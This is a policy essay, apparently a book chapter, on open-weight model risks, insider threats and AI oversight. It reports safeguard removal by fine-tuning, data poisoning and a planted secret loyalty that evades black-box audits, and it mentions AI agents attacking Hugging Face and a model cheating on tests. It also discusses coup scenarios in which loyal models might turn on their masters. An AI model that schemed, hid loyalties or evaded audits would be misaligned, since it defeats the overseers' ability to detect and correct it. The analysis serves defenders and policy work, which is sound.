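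*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story carried by WXXI News, reports that the platform Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered with one common technique, up from about 600 in 2024. Using a wider set of labels, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July.

The tenfold rise is good evidence that altering a model has become easy, but weak evidence of how many people use altered models to do harm. The models run on users' own computers, so their developers can't see what anyone asks. NPR found only anecdotes: people making pornography, a forum member recommending Weidmann's tool to somebody planning scam calls, and a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives. Altered models also have lawful uses, since security researchers need models that don't refuse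 and police may use one to simulate a terrorist attack.

Removing refusals doesn't make a model more capable, so what a builder gains from an altered model depends on how capable the best open-weight models are.

### The lag behind closed models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index of general ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. This test is lenient, because it counts the open model as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of repeated estimates. When the researchers required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average gap grew to six months.

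AISI measured only cyber skills. It first gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI then had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers this second result weaker evidence because it comes from a smaller set of tests. The simulated networks also lack active defenders, so they are easier to attack than well-defended real ones.

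Other measurements fall in or near the same range. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, matched GLM-5.2 with a closed model from December 2025 on overall ability and with one from February 2026 on cyber skills. Lyptus Research, whose study The Decoder covered, based its measurement on 291 offensive cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a later result for GLM-5.3, Zhipu's successor to GLM-5.2.

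| Measured by | What the test covers | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | The best available each day | 4 months on average; 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber skills | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
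| Lyptus Research | Offensive cyber tasks | Several | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. Lyptus Research found that the length of tasks the best models can complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, if open models are 5.7 months behind, they can complete tasks about half as long.

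The gap is also wider on the hardest work. AISI and CAISI jointly tested how well Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, could develop attacks against known flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder reports that, according to CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32%, better than GLM-5.2 but below the leading American models' average of about 76%.

GLM-5.3 seems to have closed much of the gap on one such test within weeks. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that it produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners in April. Anthropic ran this comparison, competes with Zhipu, and has accused Zhipu of copying Claude, so Epoch AI's broader finding of six to seven months is a safer basis for planning.

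Most of the known errors make the lag look shorter than it is. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers can't practise on, and that leading companies don't release all their best models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* adds that American companies often hold a finished model for months before selling it, while Chinese laboratories use that time to keep improving theirs. One error makes the lag look longer, because AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, whereas a determined attacker would.

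### Falling costs and a moving frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, explains why AI capabilities spread. Chips get cheaper for the same performance, and better training methods need fewer operations to reach the same result. More people can therefore afford any given capability (the "access effect"), and everyone gets more capability for the same money (the "performance effect"). Because the performance effect also benefits the developers with the largest budgets, they move ahead while others reach their previous level.

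Suppose that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, and that reaching it costs $200 million today:

$200 million ÷ 3^4 ≈ $2.5 million

A criminal group could perhaps afford that after four years. A leading developer still spending $200 million that year would get 81 times as much effective training as it gets today.

The capability can spread much faster than this, because most people don't need to train a model themselves if one developer with enough money reaches the capability and publishes the weights. Zhipu did so with GLM-5.3 less than five months after Mythos Preview appeared. The hardware needed to run such models is a smaller obstacle than it looks. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year.

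Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the largest developers will usually discover a dangerous capability first, so they can warn governments and help to prepare defences before others have it. These developers will also have stronger models when the capability spreads. That advantage is useful against software attacks, because a better model can find and repair flaws before a weaker one exploits them. It is much less useful against a weapon that a stronger model can't stop once somebody has released it.

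### When defenders need nine months

A restriction gives defenders time to prepare, and the lag limits how much. Suppose that they need nine months after a closed model first shows a new skill at breaking into software. They have to find the flaws it can exploit, write repairs and get everyone to install them. With a lag of four to seven months, the shortfall is:

9 − 7 = 2 months

9 − 4 = 5 months

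The restriction ends two to five months before defenders would finish repairing their systems. It still helps. If they worked at a steady pace, 44% to 78% of systems would be safe when the open model arrived. The remaining systems would probably belong to small firms and public bodies with few technical staff, so the harm could be disproportionately large.

The result also depends on when defenders start. The lag is measured from the closed model's release, so a developer that gave defenders its model two months earlier would cut the shortfall to between zero and three months. During the months that American companies spend testing a model internally, hospitals and browser makers can't prepare for it unless they know what it can do.

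Defenders can also shorten the nine months, and for some attacks they have no alternative. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could take security repairs that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet delivered to users, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. It did this for six Firefox releases. Every new repair creates another such opportunity. Delivering repairs faster will help Firefox's users, but restricting a future model won't, because GLM-5.3 is already available to download.

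### Filtering knowledge out of the training data

A developer who wants to publish weights safely can leave dangerous material out of pretraining, so that the model has no dangerous knowledge to unlock. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. The filtering took less than 1% of the training computation, and the models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

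The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards had been added after pretraining. By the usual estimate, the largest attack needed:

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations

A single data-centre chip could finish that training in about nine hours, for $26. The result is still impressive compared with earlier safeguards, some of which fail after a few minutes of training. It doesn't show that filtering would stop a state laboratory with far more computing power. Most attackers, though, would find it harder to collect that much specialised text than to rent the chip.

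Later work suggests that data filtering may become more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered models, which were still small by commercial standards, did about as well on medical text as unfiltered models trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

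Filtering has a serious weakness for AI systems that use tools. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found with a search tool. Kawin Ethayarajh, of the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that a model that lacks information about a danger may also fail to detect when somebody is using the model for harm. OpenAI nevertheless used filtering for its open-weight GPT-OSS models.

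Developers can filter out dangerous knowledge of biology more easily than knowledge of hacking. Few customers need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but programmers need much of the same knowledge as attackers to write and repair software, so a model without it would be poor at coding.

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data cannot remove harmful aims, because such aims require no rare knowledge. ChaosGPT got its aims from a few lines of text. Paulo and colleagues made open-weight models broadly misaligned with about 300 examples of bad advice, whereas in *Deep Ignorance*, further training on 300 million tokens was not enough to overcome the filtering. The two experiments measured different things, but they suggest that someone with the weights can change a model's behaviour with far less training data than they would need to restore its missing knowledge.

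Training data can still influence the aims a model has by default. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on varying amounts of text about AI systems that behave well or badly. Adding text about well-behaved systems cut the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, and part of the effect survived later training. This could protect a careless builder who downloads the model and never thinks about its aims, but a malicious builder would write different instructions or fine-tune the model again.

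### Delaying a release

Zhipu announced on 14 August 2026 that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime it shared the model with selected partners, and it planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote an observer who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay.

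*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Zhipu's temporary limits with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest cyber models. In the nine-month example, two extra weeks would reduce the shortfall to between 1.5 and 4.5 months. The delay therefore mainly helps defenders who already know which systems to repair and can start at once.

Zhipu also said it would use the time to strengthen the model's safeguards, but the safeguards did little in later tests. Irregular, a company that tests models' attack skills, ran the published version through 13 simulated attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. Kumari writes that Anthropic made an altered version of the model that refused less often and could still do most of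 its normal work.

A longer delay would be more useful. A developer could sell access to a model through its service for six months, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turned up. Monitoring would show how builders use the model for harmful systems as well as what information it can provide, so the delay would at least produce evidence about harmful aims. But the developer could lose users to a rival that publishes sooner, and the rival's model would make the delay pointless.

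### Removal from hosting platforms

Most people find altered models through a few websites, and those sites could remove them. Stokel-Walker reported on 11 November 2026 that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, while many other models stripped of their safeguards stayed up. He questions how the platform follows its own content policy, which has become a more pressing issue since Nvidia bought the company.

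The platform's record with sexual deepfakes is similar. Hugging Face forbids sexual images of people who have not consented. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that the platform removed some tools for making such images after earlier investigations but continued to host many others. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that the European non-profit AI Forensics audited apps running on Hugging Face's own service and found that only 3% of them checked what they produced. Hugging Face has more control over these apps than over a downloaded model, because it can switch them off.

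Part of the difficulty is deciding what to remove. A model advertised or described as a tool for crime is an easy case. A model that simply never refuses may serve a criminal or a security researcher, and its file doesn't show what the next user wants. GitHub, which uses a different test, told the Financial Times that it bans direct support for unlawful attacks but allows code that could be used to develop malware, because such code has educational value.

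Removing altered models from hosting platforms would mostly stop people who aren't trying very hard. Anyone who already has a copy keeps it, and other sites can host the same files. Weidmann told NPR that he was working to keep his tool available if the platforms acted against altered models. If Hugging Face removed every model labeled as altered, uploaders would also stop using the labels, making the models harder to count. Removal could still prevent some harm with little downside, because an impulsive teenager is less likely than a professional criminal to search for another site.

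### Protection from theft

Restricting who can have a model's weights stops working once somebody publishes a copy. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody posted them on a public forum. Zhipu's temporary programme would avoid that risk if the partners used the model on Zhipu's computers without receiving a copy, an arrangement Shevlane recommended.

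A thief who breaks in from outside has to move a very large file. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Over a connection that carries a billion bits a second, the copy would take:

1.6 × 10^13 ÷ 10^9 = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

If the computers holding the weights could send out only ten million bits a second, copying the weights out would take more than 18 days. That would give the security team time to notice. The limit would hardly affect customers, because written answers are tiny by comparison. But it would not stop someone who can change the limit or who carries the weights out on a disk.

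Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described 38 ways to steal weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) and proposed five levels of security. They thought resisting the most capable states would require much more investment over several years. Developers should probably first try to stop criminal groups, who are easier to keep out than states and more likely to sell or publish what they steal. A state that stole a model might keep it secret, so the theft would not give anyone else access sooner.

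Securing a model's weights against theft protects its knowledge and its intended behaviour equally well, because a thief without the weights cannot alter either. It does not stop a rival from independently developing the same capability and publishing it.

### The case for open weights

Open weights have benefits that a closed service can't match, and AISI lists several. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' data to anyone, and a company can adapt one to its work and rely on it not to change. Researchers can look inside the model, which some safety research requires. Paulo and colleagues, for example, used open-weight models to study emergent misalignment.

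Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run. AISI estimates that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of the closed Claude models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far. Lower costs help attackers too, but defenders have far more systems to check and are usually the ones who must justify the spending.

Relying on a provider also carries risk, because users can lose access. When the US government ordered Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals from its best models in June 2026, the company suspended those models for everyone. No one could have suspended a model that a hospital was running from downloaded weights. Weidmann argues more broadly that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, this would entrench the existing distribution of power.

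The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's agents. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems which stop one attack can help to stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos is right that hospitals adapt more slowly, but withholding the next open model won't help them patch their systems any faster against the models that criminals already have.

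### Restriction or resilience

Helen Toner, who works on technology policy at Georgetown University, argued in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that trying to keep a capability from spreading would require ever more intrusive controls as it became cheaper. She proposed treating the time between its first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer", in which society prepares. A temporary restriction is consistent with this view, as long as it is not the whole plan.

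In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that restrictions on who may have powerful AI are hard to enforce and make society fragile by concentrating the technology in a few companies whose failure would affect everyone. They would put most defences where the harm occurs. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, but the recipient's email service can check the sender and the links. For an agent that attacks computers, the equivalent defences would be quick fixes for software flaws, logins that thieves can't reuse, and backups that an intruder can't reach.

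JadePuffer illustrates both the strength of this position and its main difficulty. The agent got in through a flaw that a free patch would have fixed, and a separate backup would have limited what it could destroy. Both defences would have worked whichever model the agent used. But resilience depends on owners putting such defences in place promptly, and this one still hadn't installed the patch more than a year after its release, which is longer than any lag in the table.

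The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most serious argument on the other side in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories, but physicists did not know this in advance. If people could have made them at home from common materials, a few malicious people could have destroyed cities, and no ordinary defence would have been quick or complete enough. Bostrom argued that nobody has good grounds for assuming that no such technology is coming, though he did not claim to know that one is.

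If AI ever provides a capability of that kind, "prepare while it spreads" is bad advice. But Bostrom's argument gives little support to a restriction that lasts four to seven months, because a black ball is just as destructive when it arrives late. He proposed far-reaching surveillance and effective global governance, which carry obvious dangers. One company can't supply these through access tiers, and even a national law against publishing weights would not bind a developer in another country. A short delay would help only if governments used it to block another step toward causing the harm, for example by controlling the materials a weapon requires.

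The two sides disagree less about ordinary cyberattacks than their general statements suggest. Both can accept a restriction that gives defenders a head start, provided somebody uses the extra time. They disagree mainly about capabilities for which defences would come too late or not at all. The answer may differ between software and biology, because people can copy a software repair to millions of machines in days, while a vaccine needs trials, factories and clinics.

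Advocates of restriction should therefore have to name the capability they fear and show that existing open-weight models don't provide it. If they want a temporary limit, they need evidence that defenders will finish important work before it ends. If they believe no defence is possible, they need a way to stop every developer who could publish the weights, including those in countries that don't share their view. They can't establish any of this by testing a closed model's abilities.

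Advocates of resilience must show that a defence exists for each serious harm and can reach the people least able to protect themselves within the lag. They must also say how much damage they would accept before that defence arrives. General evidence that society adapted to earlier technologies is not enough, because those technologies usually spread over years.

Researchers could already measure much of this for cyberattacks. Anthropic's partners began using Mythos Preview to find software flaws in April 2026, and Zhipu published the GLM-5.3 weights in August. Researchers could count the share of those flaws that users had repaired by August, separately for large companies, small firms and hospitals. That would be better evidence about the value of a head start than either side's general arguments.

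## Limiting what insiders can direct

A developer's employees can use its newest models months before customers can. Some work with versions that have no safeguards, and some can change the weights or the training pipeline (the data, code and machines that produce a model). Controls on customers would not stop an employee from planting a harmful aim in a model, and the company would then deliver the altered model to its customers.

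A manager or colleagues might notice an engineer who tried to use AI to build a harmful system. A chief executive chooses the managers and can shorten the tests or approve an exception to the rules. Controls that work on engineers may therefore fail against the people who run the company.

### How a hidden loyalty could spread

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out what such a leader might do. They argue that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. One of their routes depends on hidden loyalties and has roughly five steps:

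1. AI systems become good enough to do AI research, and a leading developer replaces most of its researchers with systems that obey its leaders.
2. A leader orders these systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to that leader.
3. Each loyal generation helps to build the next one and passes the loyalty on.
4. Outside testers miss the loyalty because their own AI is weaker, or because they can't examine the models' internals and training data.
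5. Governments and armed forces adopt the models, or weapons that the models designed, and these systems eventually act together on the leader's orders.

Replacing staff with obedient AI systems removes people who might have objected. In 2025, Forethought judged that planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model took so much technical work that somebody would probably notice. Any of the people involved could refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. Soldiers and officials provide similar protection against an ordinary coup, because a leader needs their cooperation unless obedient AI systems can carry out the orders instead.

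The argument is about AI that is far more capable than today's and better than the top human experts in fields such as weapons development and hacking. It also assumes that important institutions come to rely on such systems.

### Where the argument is weak

The first step has begun but is far from complete. METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to AI. But according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. People still do that work and can object to it. However, a leader would only have to replace those who understand the part of the training that matters.

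At the second step, the AI systems might refuse. Forethought recommends training them to reject requests to insert secret loyalties. But refusals are unreliable, since only some of OpenAI's agents declined to join the attack on Hugging Face. Developers would also struggle to define what to refuse, because safety researchers also plant hidden aims in models, to practise finding them.

The third step has the least evidence behind it. Experiments have shown that one model can pass a behavioural trait to another through training data that looks harmless, but this is far from showing that a loyalty would survive several generations of new designs. A leader would also have to trust that the models were really loyal. Forethought accepts that they might only appear loyal, help with the coup, and then take power for themselves. That would be no better for everyone else, but the risk of it might deter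 a cautious leader.

Armed forces could block the fifth step by testing systems carefully and buying them from several developers. Forethought argues that testing at purchase may come too late if the developer's internal systems are already disloyal and have prepared the product to pass the tests. Coups have also succeeded with only a few battalions, so a partly automated army might be enough to carry one out. Buying from several developers is the stronger defence, because one company's systems can monitor another's. That defence would fail if all the suppliers used the same company's models to design their products.

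Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high", which goes further than the argument supports. The steps describe how a coup could happen, not how likely it is. Suppose that each step has a 50% chance of happening once the previous ones have:

0.5^5 ≈ 0.03

With an 80% chance at each step, the result is about 33%. Nobody has the evidence to choose between these figures, or to show that either is close.

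A hidden loyalty could do harm without a coup. An insider might make a model recommend one company's products to government buyers. The insider would only need to plant the behaviour and get it past the testers, so developers have good reason to guard against hidden loyalties even if a coup is very unlikely.

### What researchers have planted and found

Planting a simple behaviour takes surprisingly little. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and slipped harmful documents into the training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data. Instead, about 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model learned from over 40 times as much text as the smallest. If each document had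 2,000 tokens, the planted share of the largest data set would be:

250 × 2,000 ÷ (2.6 × 10^11) ≈ 2 tokens in a million

The planted behaviour was crude, since the model only had to produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. A loyal model would have to recognise when its master's interests were at stake, choose an action that served them, and behave normally the rest of the time.

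Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, came closer to planting a loyalty and found it much harder than planting a response to a set phrase. They fine-tuned three sizes of an open-weight model, Qwen 2.5, to favour one particular politician. They trained the models to encourage violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, and otherwise to behave like ordinary assistants. For comparison, they taught the middle-sized model to answer a set phrase with a declaration of love for the politician. It learned this perfectly from fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty took about 60,000 conversations and still appeared in only about 70% of the situations meant to trigger it.

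Lamerton and Roger then tested whether an auditor who could only question the models would find the loyalty. Their standard tests never found it unless the auditor knew which politician to ask about, even when they knew what kind of situation triggered it. With the politician's name, the best test found the loyalty in 17% of attempts, and many tests still found nothing. An automated auditing agent without the name could not reliably tell the altered models from the originals.

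An auditor could try every possible beneficiary, but the number of tests grows quickly. With 1,000 candidates, 100 possible triggers and 20 conversations for each combination:

1,000 × 100 × 20 = 2 million conversations

The auditor would also have to run the same tests on an unaltered model. In the most leading tests, the smallest unaltered model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, though nobody had trained it to be loyal to anyone.

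Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model read 100 random conversations from each data set and rate how worrying each one was. When planted examples made up 12.5% of the data, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted. When they made up about 3%, one of the three with the highest rating was. One such discovery would be enough to start an investigation. But a sample of 100 would almost certainly miss an attack on the scale Souly and colleagues studied. With 250 planted documents among 130 million, the chance that the sample contains even one is about 1 in 5,000, so software would have to screen the entire data set. An attacker who knew about the screening could also try to write examples that look harmless.

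A 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic also suggests that auditors need inside access. Four teams searched a model for an aim that other researchers had planted in it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

These results are weak evidence about a loyalty planted by a leading developer. Lamerton and Roger used fairly small models and few test conversations, and the loyalty they trained into the models was unreliable outside the kind of conversation used in training. This unreliability makes it less useful to an attacker but also harder for an auditor to trigger. They expect that an attacker with more resources could make it more dependable. Good test results also provide only limited reassurance. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood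 Research says it is "very difficult" to make sure that evaluations reveal much beyond the settings tested.

### Controls inside the company

Suppose an executive, wanting to plant a loyalty in the next model, tells an engineer to add 5,000 conversations to its training data. Several internal controls could stop this at different points.

With separation of duties, one team prepares the data, another runs the training and a third decides whether to release the model. An engineer who can add conversations to the training data can't cancel the tests that might expose them. Forethought wants human teams to keep control of the separate stages even after AI can do all the work. The separation would give little protection if every team relied on copies of the same disloyal model.

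A rule that two people must approve each change would force the engineer to find an accomplice or fool a reviewer. This works well against a lone insider, but less well if the executive picks the reviewer or if AI writes so much code and data that nobody can read it properly. For the most sensitive actions, such as copying the weights, the second approval could come from a security officer who reports to the board rather than to the executive.

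Logs record who added the conversations and who approved them. An executive who can delete a log entry can later deny giving the order, so the company should immediately copy each entry to somebody outside the executive's control. It can also store a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The fingerprint would reveal tampering after training, but not poisoned data used in training. Somebody also has to read the logs. OpenAI had logs of the Hugging Face attack but was slow to connect the attack to its own agents.

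The executive may want to use a version of the model without safeguards to write the conversations, because the ordinary version might refuse. Forethought suggests making such versions available only through a service that logs their use, requiring several people's permission, or not creating them at all. But any employee who can fine-tune a model can remove its safeguards, so the limit has to cover fine-tuning too. That would slow down safety researchers, who routinely fine-tune models.

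An independent audit of training would help if the engineer and the reviewer were both involved in the plan. The auditors would need the training data, the code and the history of changes to it. An audit limited to questioning the finished model would probably miss the loyalty, as it did in Lamerton and Roger's tests.

Finally, the engineer could report the order. Whistleblower protection provides a safe way to do so and guarantees against retaliation. It can expose a scheme that nobody designed a control for, but it depends on people being involved in the research, and automation would remove them. Forethought proposes that AI systems alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup, though a leader planning one would presumably try to train that behaviour out first.

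A determined leader could dismantle many of these controls. Forethought concedes this but expects other powerful people to resist, and thinks many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. That is a good reason to set up the controls early, while leaders have little to gain from removing them. Setting them up early offers less protection against a leader who already has the board's support.

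### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a one-page document with four layers of control. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

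The board committee may be the most useful layer against hidden loyalties because it is the only one inside the company that ranks above the chief executive, though its usefulness depends heavily on who chooses its members. The law firm's list of dangers covers cyber, biological and chemical threats and models that break into computer systems, but not executives who misuse a model.

The accord is voluntary. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it sets no common auditor or single testing method, so each company can largely decide who examines it and how. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) calls this kind of gap a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements.

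### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI soon made the same commitment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators have access similar to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, follow decisions about it and talk to staff directly. This access is much better suited to finding a hidden loyalty than questioning a finished model is.

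Anthropic named its first partner, the consulting company Accenture, on 18 September. The choice raised doubts about Accenture's independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Their concern is reasonable, because Accenture could lose a valuable partner if it wrote a harsh report.

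The right to publish was also in dispute. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports. Both companies worried about trade secrets.

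On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access the company is developing.

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
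| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public | |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

Anthropic has given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Their ability to find a hidden loyalty depends largely on whether they can read the training data and code, which the announcement leaves unclear. Six people would also have to rely heavily on software to examine so much material, and they should not rely only on Anthropic's models, which might share the loyalty.

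METR's November report on Anthropic's pace of research came from an older, separate project, but it gives an idea of how redactions work in practice. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR disclosed that the redactions covered some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. That may be true, but a company could give the same reasons for hiding training details that would expose a loyalty. METR's right to object publicly to a redaction is therefore an important protection, even though it can't reveal what is missing.

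OpenAI had made less visible progress by early October. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. It had also just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. The public evidence doesn't show who is right. But Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and evaluators learn much less from frightened staff. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews, which would help if employees also knew in advance what they may disclose.

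### Who holds the keys

Restricting outsiders' access to AI makes insiders more powerful by comparison. When a developer withholds its best hacking or research model from the public, its leaders still have access, and fewer outsiders have the means to check how they use it. A rule meant to stop criminals from building harmful agents can therefore make it easier for an executive to build a hidden loyalty into a model.

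Forethought would deal with this by sharing dangerous capabilities with several independent groups instead of publishing them or leaving them with one person. People who defend critical computer systems would get hacking capabilities first. Employees and auditors would share the research capabilities, so that no executive could create a loyalty too sophisticated for them to detect. Military capabilities would stay restricted, with several government bodies overseeing them.

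Sharing increases the risk of leaks, but a small group adds little. Suppose that 50 auditors, officials and legislators from different parties get the same model as the executives. If each has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the same as an approved user of an access tier, the probability of a leak in a given year is about 5%, compared with about 95% for a tier of 3,000 people. A 5% risk seems acceptable for most capabilities if it ensures that a company's leaders are never the only people who can use them. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, even 5% may be too much, and the group would have to be smaller. Its members would also need enough computing power to repeat the company's tests, because an executive with thousands of chips can do far more with the same model than someone who only has an account.

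## Setting rules through government

Companies can abandon controls they adopted voluntarily, but a government can make controls compulsory, even for companies that would never have volunteered. It can also prosecute people who build harmful systems. Its rules can cover providers, companies that rent out computing power, builders, and the developers of the most capable models. Providers and developers are often the same companies, but rules about who may use a model differ from rules about how its developer tests and guards it.

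### Reviewing models before release

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber skills to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, whom officials help to choose. Taking part is voluntary, and the order does not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

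The administration had considered a stricter approach. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested approving models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) still describes the order as significant because it gives the government a permanent process for testing models before release.

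The review would have done little about the harmful systems known so far. JadePuffer's operator probably used an open-weight model, and the agent MJ Rathbun needed no hacking skills to defame someone. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, and the order's 30-day period applies to sharing a model with partners, not to a company's own use of it.

The order may do more to help defenders. It directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to defensive tools and, where appropriate, to the covered models. It also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. But lawful customers may have to wait up to a month longer for a new model, and a foreign developer that ignores the process can use that month to catch up.

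### Excluding foreign nationals

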